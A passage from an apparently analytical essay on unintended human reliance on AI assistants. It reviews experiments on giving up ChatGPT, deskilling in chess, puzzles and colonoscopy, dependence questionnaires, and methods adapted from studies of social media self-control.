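Surprisingly, 8% failed to go without AI for even one day. If 8% of people had failed on each day independently, only about 31% would have lasted two weeks. But 81% did, which suggests that most people who can stop for a day can stop for much longer. The larger bonus must have helped, since the one-day group earned only $5.71 for complying. Most of these users, then, could do without AI for two weeks when they had a block and a good reason. The students in *Stuck in a Spiral* had deadlines to meet, with neither a block nor a good reason to stop.

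The experiment admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who wanted more, whether because AI was worth more to them at work or because they could not face being without it. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 1,250 met all the criteria, which also included at least 15 minutes of use a day. The compliance rates therefore probably overstate how easily regular users in general could stop.

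To estimate the effect of the longer break, Zhao and colleagues compared how much each group had changed since before it:

effect = (change in the 14-day group) − (change in the one-day group)

The estimated effect on loneliness was −0.10 standard deviations, as it would be if loneliness had fallen by 0.15 in the first group and by 0.05 in the second. This is a small effect, which would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more. They found no significant change in mood or general well-being.

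Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to others and answer accordingly. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to reduce this problem. Daily surveys make the result somewhat more convincing, because participants reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. The 14-day group reported more interactions, and the difference grew as the break went on. In their written answers, about 8% mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, but 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

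If the effect is real, people's own later judgement is harder to use as a standard for reliance. The woman who used AI on 12 tasks and thinks that 9 would have been right is unlikely to have counted the chat she missed by not asking a colleague about a spreadsheet. Loneliness fell more during the break among participants who had been using ChatGPT for longer, while daily time spent on it made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, which would make such losses harder to notice. But people who took up ChatGPT early may also differ from later users in other ways.

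Two weeks after the break, the researchers asked participants about their AI use again. This is close to the test for habit in which researchers pay people to use AI less and then stop paying. The 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. But in the ChatGPT usage data that 326 participants shared, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The 14-day group did spend about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it, or roughly five minutes a day, but something other than the longer break could have caused that drop.

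The reports and the records may both be right, because participants could have cut back on other assistants, which would not appear in the ChatGPT data. Participants who shared their data may also differ from those who did not. It is just as possible that people who had gone two weeks without AI came to see themselves as lighter users and answered accordingly. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that a two-week break weakens the habit, though the data may be too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

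The 14-day group was still less lonely at this point, by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group. The differences in competence and autonomy had not been significant when the break ended. Feeling more autonomous could mean that people were now using AI as they wished, even if they used it as much as before. Zhao and colleagues did not report asking how much participants wanted or planned to use AI after the break, so it is unclear whether those who returned to their old level had meant to.

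## What growing reliance does to skill

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using it, and most of them went two weeks without AI. This doesn't show whether they could do the work as well as they once did.

Someone who does badly alone after relying on an assistant may have lost a skill, never learned it, or stopped trying for a while. For example, she may know how to add fractions but have got used to a chatbot doing it for her. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a test before people use AI, a comparison group that practises without it, and another test some time later, but few studies have all three.

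### Twelve weeks of chess with a help button

The longest controlled experiment on this question used chess. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes how Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained more than 200 chess club members for 12 weeks on a custom-built app. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders*, gives the number as 216. All the players had already trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Each received $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

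All the students played against a chess engine set to their own level. When a position offered an especially good move, the app alerted the student without showing the move. Afterwards it either confirmed that the student had found the move or revealed it with an explanation. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any moment, along with the idea behind it and a likely continuation. Poulidis reports in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* that the button was the only difference between the groups.

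Students without the button improved their unaided performance by 64%, and students with it improved by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained when the researchers retested the students weeks after the training ended, so a passing drop in effort can't explain it. Glessmer adds that both groups learned more than players who had not used the app, although the researchers did not assign those players at random. The students with the button therefore gained skill, but less than they could have.

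In the training games, by contrast, the button seemed useful. Students who had it played significantly better at first, and the others caught up only gradually, without extra help.

The loss came from asking for help with positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Asking about very easy positions, or ones far beyond the student's ability, made little difference. This makes sense because students learn little from finding an obvious move and cannot find a hopelessly difficult one. This finding is less secure than the comparison between the groups because students chose when to press the button. The researchers call the hard but reachable positions the "zone of proximal development". Glessmer objects to the name because the psychologist Lev Vygotsky used it for problems that learners can solve with other people's help.

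Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. Many said pressing it made them feel they had accomplished less. If learning were proportional to games played, playing 24% fewer would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%, accounting for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The true share is probably smaller, because people usually learn less from their last games than from their first. Most of the loss must then have come from learning less in each game.

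Strong players lost as much as weak ones. Motivated students lost less, but even they learned less with the button than without it. The researchers describe motivation in INSEAD Knowledge as the hours a student spent on chess each week before the study, but in Knowledge at Wharton as playing for enjoyment instead of external rewards. If hours were the measure, the motivated students may have lost less because they got more of their practice elsewhere, such as at a club, without the button, and not because they had more self-control.

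### Why the students asked for more help

Students with the button pressed it about 5 times per game in the first week and about 11 times, or once every three to four moves, by the twelfth. The help itself did not improve over that time. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the team chose chess partly because tools like ChatGPT keep changing. The students were getting better at chess, so they should have needed less help with any given position.

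But their positions may have become harder. The engine adapted to each student's level, and if it estimated that level from games in which the student had used the button, it would have matched her with opponents too strong for her to face alone, and she would have needed more help to keep up. The researchers do not discuss this possibility in their public accounts of the experiment. Longer games would also have raised the number of requests per game. To settle the matter, one could compare how often the same student asked for help in equally difficult positions early and late in the training.

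The main result would hold even if students faced harder opponents, because the button would still have caused the harder matchups. But the explanation would change, since some of their extra requests would have come from being overmatched rather than from weak resolve.

Rewards may have mattered too. The app's leaderboard ranked students on engagement and performance. If assisted games counted towards the ranking, a student could sensibly press the button to move up, even if she knew it taught her nothing.

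The claim that students knew they relied on the button too much comes from surveys after the study and follow-up interviews. One student said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." INSEAD Knowledge concludes that the students knew the risks but chose immediate ease anyway, which would fit present bias. However, answers given after 12 weeks show what students believed by then. A student may have realised that the button was hurting her only after she did badly on a test without it. To find out whether students foresaw how much they would use it, the researchers would have had to ask them in the first week how often they expected to press the button in the twelfth.

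The surveys suggest a preference gap. When the researchers asked what kind of training students would choose in future, 40% of those who had had the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer in that group. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation, which would make "no tips" a commitment device. But that option would also remove the automatic alerts, and some students may just have found tips annoying. The choice was also hypothetical, so it didn't affect the training they received.

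### Unaided work minutes after using AI

Much shorter exposure can also affect how people perform alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked alone. After about ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning and everyone got three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

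| | Solved after using AI | Solved by those who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. Weak solvers with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the sample. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. A 6-point gap is equivalent to one in every five or six people solving one fewer problem out of three. The difference in how often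 people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

Giving up explains part of the gap. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for people who had worked alone. Some of this remaining difference may reflect half-hearted attempts. The rest could come from missed practice, because the people who worked alone had practiced fractions for ten minutes while many of the AI users had copied answers. Ten minutes is far too short for an adult to forget how to add fractions, so these experiments can't show the loss of an old skill.

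They also don't show how long the effect lasts. Participants received the same payment regardless of how well they did, and people who have just lost a convenient tool have little reason to struggle with a task that doesn't matter to them. Their persistence may have recovered within the hour. Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether they build up with daily use.

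In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had never had AI. The remaining 12% said they had not used the assistant at all, yet they solved 89%. Because they did so much better than people who couldn't use it, they must have differed from the rest in ways that the short test at the start did not detect. People who asked only for hints may have differed too, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

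Light use also looked harmless in an experiment on logic puzzles, reported in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In each puzzle, the 132 adults put six objects in order by following a set of rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which most of them could get help, then alone again. The help revealed the correct positions of either one or three objects, and using it lowered their score slightly.

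The researchers compared people who asked for help with people who performed similarly at the start but never asked. Those who used help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.2 objects correctly, compared with 5.0 for their counterparts, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Those who used help less placed 4.9 or 5.0 objects correctly, compared with 4.6 for their counterparts, a difference that could be due to chance. There were only 24 heavy users and 36 light users. They also chose how much help to take, and someone who was tired or found the puzzles confusing might both ask for more help and learn less.

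To deal with this problem, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They randomly assigned participants to lose 0.1 points for each object they had revealed, lose 0.18 points, or work without help. People who lost 0.1 points made 6.7 requests on average, twice as many as those who lost 0.18. They also improved least, placing 1.32 more objects correctly per minute in the last phase than in the first, compared with 1.66 more for those who lost 0.18 points and 1.95 more for those without help.

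This evidence is weak, because the study had 124 participants and the result would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had earlier found help easier to get were slower. Still, the study suggests that making help slightly easier to get can increase reliance and reduce learning. In a further analysis, people who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. Someone who asks for help often, but tries hard first, may therefore learn more than someone who asks less often but does so straight away.

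### Effects that last for weeks

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui waited much longer before testing people. The study randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to learn about artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or with traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

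A temporary drop in effort would have ended long before then, so these students probably learned less or forgot the material sooner. Judging by the reported statistics, only 85 of the 120 took the final test. The test was a surprise, so students can't have stayed away out of fear of it, but those who missed it may still have differed between the groups. The experiment also took place in late 2024 and used an AI assistant with fewer safeguards than a tutor designed for teaching would have.

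The best-known experiment on how AI affects programmers' skills is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). As Wu, Belem and colleagues summarise it, AI assistance weakened people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Programmers need these skills to notice an assistant's mistakes. Some ways of working with AI preserved learning because they kept people thinking. Liu, Christian and colleagues point out that the sample was small. The experiment also studied how people form new skills, so it doesn't show that an experienced programmer who relies on AI for a year will forget how to debug.

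### Doctors after AI-assisted colonoscopy

Medicine offers a better test of whether experts lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for growths that could become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Researchers can then switch the system off and count how often doctors find growths without it.

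A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues raised concern about lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors performed without AI. Before their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of patients. After they had used AI routinely, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives the uncertainty range for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

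These doctors had the skill beforehand, so this looks like deskilling. But the study compared two periods and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients may have been harder to examine or less likely to have growths, although the researchers accounted for age and sex. Doctors could also have paid less attention when the system was off without getting worse at recognising adenomas. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a warning that needs further testing.

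A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

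| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI. Their rate appeared slightly higher after they stopped than before they started, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Experienced doctors did about equally well throughout.

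This is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range for the last phase runs from odds 24% lower than at the start to odds 12% higher. They started at a rate of 28.3%, so their final rate could be between about 23% and 31%. The trial is therefore compatible with a fall of five percentage points. The Polish study found a fall of six, though in adenomas and not in polyps of a certain size, so the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

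The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and they might have improved in that time if they had never used AI. Without a comparison group, the trial can't show whether AI held them back. However, the passage of time made no significant difference to detection, which suggests that they might not have improved much anyway.

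### When help becomes necessary

Losing skill could change why a person relies on AI. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time on her own, the AI is right 75% of the time, and she would accept a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy to avoid the effort. She should do the task herself, because the AI would have to be right at least 80% of the time to be worth using. If she hands the task over anyway for several months because she is tired or busy, her own accuracy may drop to 82%. The AI then has to be right only 72% of the time, so using it is the better choice even when she has plenty of energy.

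At first she used AI because she gave in to temptation, but later she needed the help. If she knows she now makes more mistakes alone, she will probably plan to use AI and later approve of having used it. Her plan gap and her preference gap would then both disappear, while her reliance stayed high. Someone who measured only those gaps would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

For this to become a loop, relying on AI has to reduce skill, and lower skill has to increase reliance. The chess experiment supports the first step, at least for learners, because the researchers assigned the button at random. The evidence for the second step is weaker. When Wu, Yao and colleagues offered help that revealed three objects, initially weaker solvers asked for it on 37% of puzzles and stronger solvers on 22%. The weaker solvers also asked sooner. But the researchers did not change anyone's skill,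 so weaker solvers may have asked more because they enjoyed the puzzles less. After having this help, weaker solvers also believed more strongly than stronger ones that they had found a strategy. People who overrate themselves like this may not notice that they need more help than before.

Nobody appears to have shown both steps in the same people over time. The chess students don't show the whole loop, because although they learned less and asked for more and more help, their play still improved. If lack of skill had been driving their requests, they should have asked less often about positions of the same difficulty. Something else must have made them ask more, such as habit, temptation or stronger opponents.

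Relying on AI may lead people to rely on it more even if their skills don't decline. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds. Working alone then feels slower and more tiring, which makes asking AI again more attractive. They also suggest that people who rarely work alone never find out how much they can do. These ideas could explain why participants gave up sooner, but the experiments didn't measure people's expectations or whether they went on to use AI more.

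To test the loop properly, researchers could give half of a group extra practice without AI to raise their skill, then offer everyone the same assistant. The experiment would show both steps if the better-trained half asked for less help and this preserved their skill over the following months. Huang and Vishnoi's model shows that the loop can work in theory, but Fudenberg and Levine's *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026) shows that it need not. In their model, AI lets an unskilled researcher succeed but stops her from learning by doing. It can leave her worse off even if she never uses it, because resisting the temptation takes effort. Yet under some conditions AI leads her to acquire more skill.

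### Help that teaches

Several experiments suggest that the effect on skill depends more on the type of help than on whether it comes from AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they no longer had it. A version with safeguards for learning removed most of the harm, but students who used it had not clearly learned more than students who practised without AI.

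AI-generated hints have helped some students improve. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two five-week experiments with 387 high school physics students. In the first, with 121 students, low achievers who received AI-generated hints improved by 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. Medium achievers who received ordinary workbook answers got worse, so ready-made answers can hurt learning even without AI. High achievers didn't benefit, and they became less inclined to manage their own learning.

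Even an AI tutor designed for a specific course can lower students' grades and participation. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 2,379 American undergraduates access to one. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. As with the chess students who played fewer games, much of the harm may have come from students doing less of everything else. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts this trial with a study of middle school students, in which a little mathematics practice with an AI tutor showed tentative signs of helping those who were struggling. Struggling students may benefit most from hints because they would otherwise get stuck and learn nothing.

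### Skills people can afford to lose

Ibrahim and colleagues saw little harm in slower mental arithmetic, and a person may be right to let other skills decline too. Liu, Christian and colleagues argue that fractions and reading are different, because children need them to learn algebra or critical reasoning later. This is a good reason to protect children's practice, but it applies less to the adults in the experiments, most of whom had finished school and could use a calculator for the rest of their lives.

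Even in medicine, better results with AI could make up for the loss of an unaided skill. Suppose that a doctor's detection rate for growths is 28% before she starts using AI, then rises to 38% with it but falls to 22% without it. If she uses AI in a share p of her examinations, her average rate is 38p + 22(1 − p), which is above 28 whenever p is more than 37.5%. A doctor who uses AI in nearly every examination would therefore find more growths overall, even though she had become worse at finding them alone.

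This calculation assumes that the doctor's declining skill does not affect her work while she is using AI. That may be wrong, because she also has to catch the system's mistakes. Sánchez describes smaller studies in which doctors' accuracy dropped sharply when AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. A hospital can therefore safely give up unaided skill only if the AI seldom makes mistakes that a skilled doctor would have noticed. The same applies to a company whose programmers can no longer debug.

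## How to measure unintended reliance

To measure unintended reliance, researchers need to know both what a person handed to AI and what they had planned, predicted or wanted to hand over. Most instruments measure only one of these. A study should also test skill, because someone who has lost a skill may now rely on AI as much as they plan and want to, leaving no plan gap or preference gap.

| Instrument | What it captures | What it misses |
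|---|---|---|
| Dependence questionnaire | Feelings about AI and a general sense of lost control | How much work she handed over, and what she had planned |
| Log of messages or time | How often and how long she used AI | Whether she meant to, and how much work each request replaced |
| Estimate of work saved | The share of a job she handed over | Whether she meant to |
| Payments and self-set limits | Whether she wants to restrict herself, and how habits carry over | Which particular uses she regrets |
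| Plan and review of each task | Unplanned uses, unused plans and regrets | Anything she hides or misjudges |

### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure AI dependence by asking people how strongly they agree with a list of statements and adding up the answers. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use, almost all based on surveys. Some researchers wrote their own statements, and others adapted scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or computers. One study included seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

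A questionnaire can combine statements about very different things into one score. One study of ChatGPT in learning asked people whether they agreed that it was difficult to stop using, that it was like an intimate friend, and that they always preferred it for finding information. Only the first statement is about self-control, and someone may agree with the third simply because ChatGPT is useful. If one person rates the three statements 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale and another rates them 5, 3 and 3, both score 11, but only the second reports trouble stopping.

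The statements also often don't match what the researchers set out to study. Dagnino and colleagues classified seven studies that defined the problem as relying on AI for thinking, and found that only two mainly asked about that. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a similar concern that some scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from needing a tool to get things done.

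*Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* comes closer to measuring reliance, because its 20 items cover what students delegate to AI, whether memory, help with carrying out tasks, or thinking. Students who took the scale twice got very similar scores (a correlation of 0.94), but consistent answers can't show whether they meant to delegate.

People who call themselves dependent on chatbots may not look dependent on dependence scales. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet this group's overall score was on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey.

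Some of the statements bear directly on unintended reliance. The self-described dependent group gave a median answer of 2 out of 4 to a statement about often opening a chatbot without intending to. At least half of the group gave the lowest possible answer to two other statements, one about finding AI use difficult to control and one about having tried and failed to spend less time on it.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss how young adults experience dependence. But the participants may also have meant something milder by the word. The researchers pointed out in one question that people depend on glasses to see, to avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad. Someone can depend on a chatbot in that sense without wanting to stop. Other participants were clearly conflicted, such as the one who turned to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be better to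 do the work alone. A yes-or-no question about dependence groups both kinds of people together.

The survey also suggests that how often people use AI is a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts. People who described themselves as dependent typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but their sessions were about equally long. Some American states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours, but this rule would miss someone who asks for help 40 times a day for a minute each time.

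### The dispute over addiction

*Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes AI addiction as an emerging behavioural addiction, marked by compulsive use, reduced control, withdrawal and impaired functioning, but acknowledges that the condition isn't in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people describing addictive use. They found symptoms like those of other addictions, and three patterns: escapist roleplay, attachment to a companion, and endless pursuit of information. The entries show that some people feel addicted, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers selected entries that described addictive use.

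*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Critics argue that there is too little evidence of harm or impairment, and Milton and colleagues also warn against treating ordinary behaviour as an illness. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) accepts that some vulnerable people may use chatbots compulsively, but does not treat this as an established diagnosis.

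The critics' case is strongest where researchers apply the criteria for one addiction to a useful tool. An accountant may feel anxious when her spreadsheet program stops working, and use it more every year, without being addicted to it. Dolan (2026), reporting on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, writes that problematic use involves losing control, neglecting other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real harm. The review found that the studies did not show a distinct addiction. Shen and colleagues point out, however, that people with real problems also suffer if nobody diagnoses them.

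*Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) notes that the main social media questionnaires combine all answers into one score, which researchers then use to classify users as healthy or pathological and to estimate how common the problem is. If the score mixes enthusiasm with harm, the estimate will too, so the scales alone can't show how common the harm is.

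Researchers can measure unintended reliance without resolving the dispute over whether heavy AI use can be a disorder. Someone who uses AI on six more tasks a week than she planned, with no ill effects, has a gap between planned and actual use but no disorder. There may also be no gap between predicted and actual use in a person with a severe compulsion, who may foresee every relapse.

### Measuring how much work people hand over

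Before chatbots became common, researchers mostly studied AI that gave advice on a single decision. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, describe the usual measures. One is how often a person's decision matches the advice, and another is how often people switch to the AI's answer after giving a different one. For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives to the advice:

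weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer toward the AI's. If someone first guesses 100, the AI suggests 140 and they settle on 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. But a student who asks ChatGPT how to start a problem has no first answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore coded 315 conversations from autumn 2023 by whether ChatGPT was right, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right. This coding can identify overreliance, but it can miss unintended reliance, because a student who had planned to work alone and then followed a correct answer would count as relying appropriately.

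*Offloading Score* goes further by estimating how much work the tool replaced. Software records a person's screen, clicks and keystrokes, and a language model turns the recording into a list of n steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then writes out the steps an average person would have needed without it. Replacing the AI steps with these gives a longer list of m steps, and the score is the share saved:

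offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a programmer takes 10 steps, two of them with AI. Without AI, those two would have taken 4 and 6 steps, for a total of 8 + 4 + 6 = 18. AI saved her 8 of those 18 steps, so her score is 0.44. Simply counting the steps where she used AI would give only 20%.

To test the score, the researchers hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. That group averaged 0.451 and the four-hour group averaged 0.308, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group, at 15% compared with 5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.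 Ratings of mental effort barely differed between the groups.

The two groups averaged almost the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 and 18. Together with the average scores, this implies that each AI-assisted step replaced roughly eight unaided steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. Counting requests would not have shown this difference. However, the share of steps that involved AI is much easier to calculate and also separated the groups (16% against 10%, a difference with a 3% probability of arising by chance). The researchers report this share but don't compare it with their score, so it is unclear how much the estimate of unaided work adds.

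That estimate is the weakest part of the method. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the imagined steps plausible, but the person might not have taken those steps. An expert might have needed fewer steps than average, and a beginner might never have finished the task. The score also counts every step equally, though choosing how to structure a program can take far more thought than typing a function.

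The researchers suggest using the score to flag overreliance by comparing it with how well developers understood their own code afterwards. Across all 40 developers, the correlation was only −0.145. Excluding a cluster of 11 people who scored high on both measures strengthened it to −0.44, but leaving out people who don't fit a pattern will always make the pattern look stronger. Five of the 11 had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so they may have been learning from it.

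*Offloading Score* can't show whether any of this reliance was unintended, because developers with one hour may have planned to let AI do more. Researchers could find out by asking developers beforehand which parts they intend to write themselves, then calculating the score for only those parts.

### How economists measured self-control on phones

Economists have a more developed method for social media. In a 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues put an app on participants' phones that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these. The experiment then combined four measurements.

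The researchers first asked people to predict their use over the coming weeks, after reminding them how much they had used the apps recently. They could earn $1 or $5 for accurate predictions. People with no limits or payments underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%.

A random quarter of participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the next three, which suggests that a habit had weakened.

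Separately, a randomly chosen 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% of them still had limits tight enough to matter at the end. The option to set limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

Finally, the researchers measured how much people valued the limits by offering them a series of choices between keeping the limits for three weeks and giving them up for a sum of money, from $20 downwards. A few randomly selected people received what they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits.

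To get from these results to the share of use that self-control problems cause, Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed temptation completely, so that temptation directly accounts for 24.3 minutes a day. But using an app today also makes people want it more later, so temptation has a further effect through habit. The researchers estimate the strength of the habit from how quickly the effect of the payments faded:

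ρ = (12/19) − (19/56) ≈ 0.3

Here ρ is the share of the habit that survives from one three-week period to the next. If someone uses the apps a minute less every day, the stock of past use eventually settles at a level lower by ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43. The researchers estimate that each unit of this stock adds 1.15 minutes of use, so each minute of lasting reduction leads to a further 0.43 × 1.15 ≈ 0.49 minutes. That extra reduction weakens the habit again, and the full effect is

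24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the original 153 minutes. The calculation doesn't use the predictions or the $4.20, but they help to interpret the result. People foresaw all but about 6 of the 24 minutes of direct temptation, so a study that measured only the forecast gap would have found an error of 4% and missed most of the problem.

The $4.20 people would give up for the limits serves as a check. If $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes a day, about $1.09 an hour would cut it by 24. Those 24 tempting minutes therefore leave people worse off by between nothing and $1.09 an hour, or about half of $1.09 on average. Over three weeks, this comes to $4.62, which is close to the $4.20.

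But willingness to pay for a limit doesn't prove that someone needs it. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita gave people a tedious task and a chance to surf the internet, and asked what they would pay to have the temptation removed. The researchers then removed it for only some of them, watched how the others coped, and found that people had demanded more commitment than they needed.

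The 31% also depends on a simplified model, which predicts that the effect of limits will grow as habits weaken, but in the experiment the effect shrank slightly. When limits reduced time on the six apps, people spent about half of the saved time on other phone apps. The researchers also helped people set limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective. Finally, the 31% is an average across people who differ widely. In a 2026 summary, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

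### What would carry over to AI

Researchers could ask people to predict their AI use in much the same way, but counting tasks, or estimating the share of each task the assistant does, would be better than counting minutes. A person can have an assistant write a ten-page report in one minute, or spend 40 minutes arguing with a chatbot and do most of the thinking herself. As assistants get faster, the same person might spend less time with them while relying on them more.

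Payments are harder to adapt because people use AI for work. A phone user may give up an hour of Facebook for $2.50, but an employee whom AI saves two hours on a report would lose far more than $2.50 by working without it. If she turns down the money, the reason could be that AI makes her more productive, not that she finds it tempting. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by paying her to go without AI only on the kinds of task she already wants to do alone.

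Allcott and colleagues attribute the whole reduction in use from limits to temptation, which is reasonable for apps that people mostly open for pleasure. But a limit on AI would also block uses that turn out to be sensible. If a limit reduces a woman's AI use by 4 tasks a week, and she says afterwards that it got in her way on one of them, at most 3 of the 4 reflect a self-control problem.

The result would also depend on how strict the limit is. *SwitchTube* (2026) notes that limits set in Apple's Screen Time are easy to ignore, and that stricter tools generally reduce use more. Someone who overrides an easy limit all week would seem to have no use for limits, when she may just have needed a stricter one. Allcott and colleagues let some people extend a limit after a delay, randomly set between zero and 20 minutes, and did not let others extend it at all.

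A study would also have to follow total use for long enough to see whether people keep using the assistant for longer. When Acland and Chow offered voluntary limits to players of an online game, sessions became 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but people played for 5.5% more weeks. If these effects simply multiply, total play fell by about 4%, less than half the fall of about 9% from the first two effects alone.

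Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on AI assistants, with predictions, payments and self-set limits. Yu and colleagues compared one group's preferences with another group's behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues paid people to go without AI and followed them afterwards. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes a study in Bogotá in which young adults, under some conditions, found using AI more rewarding than money. But people can value a tool highly because it is useful, so this result can't show that they use AI more than they want to.

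### Counting task by task

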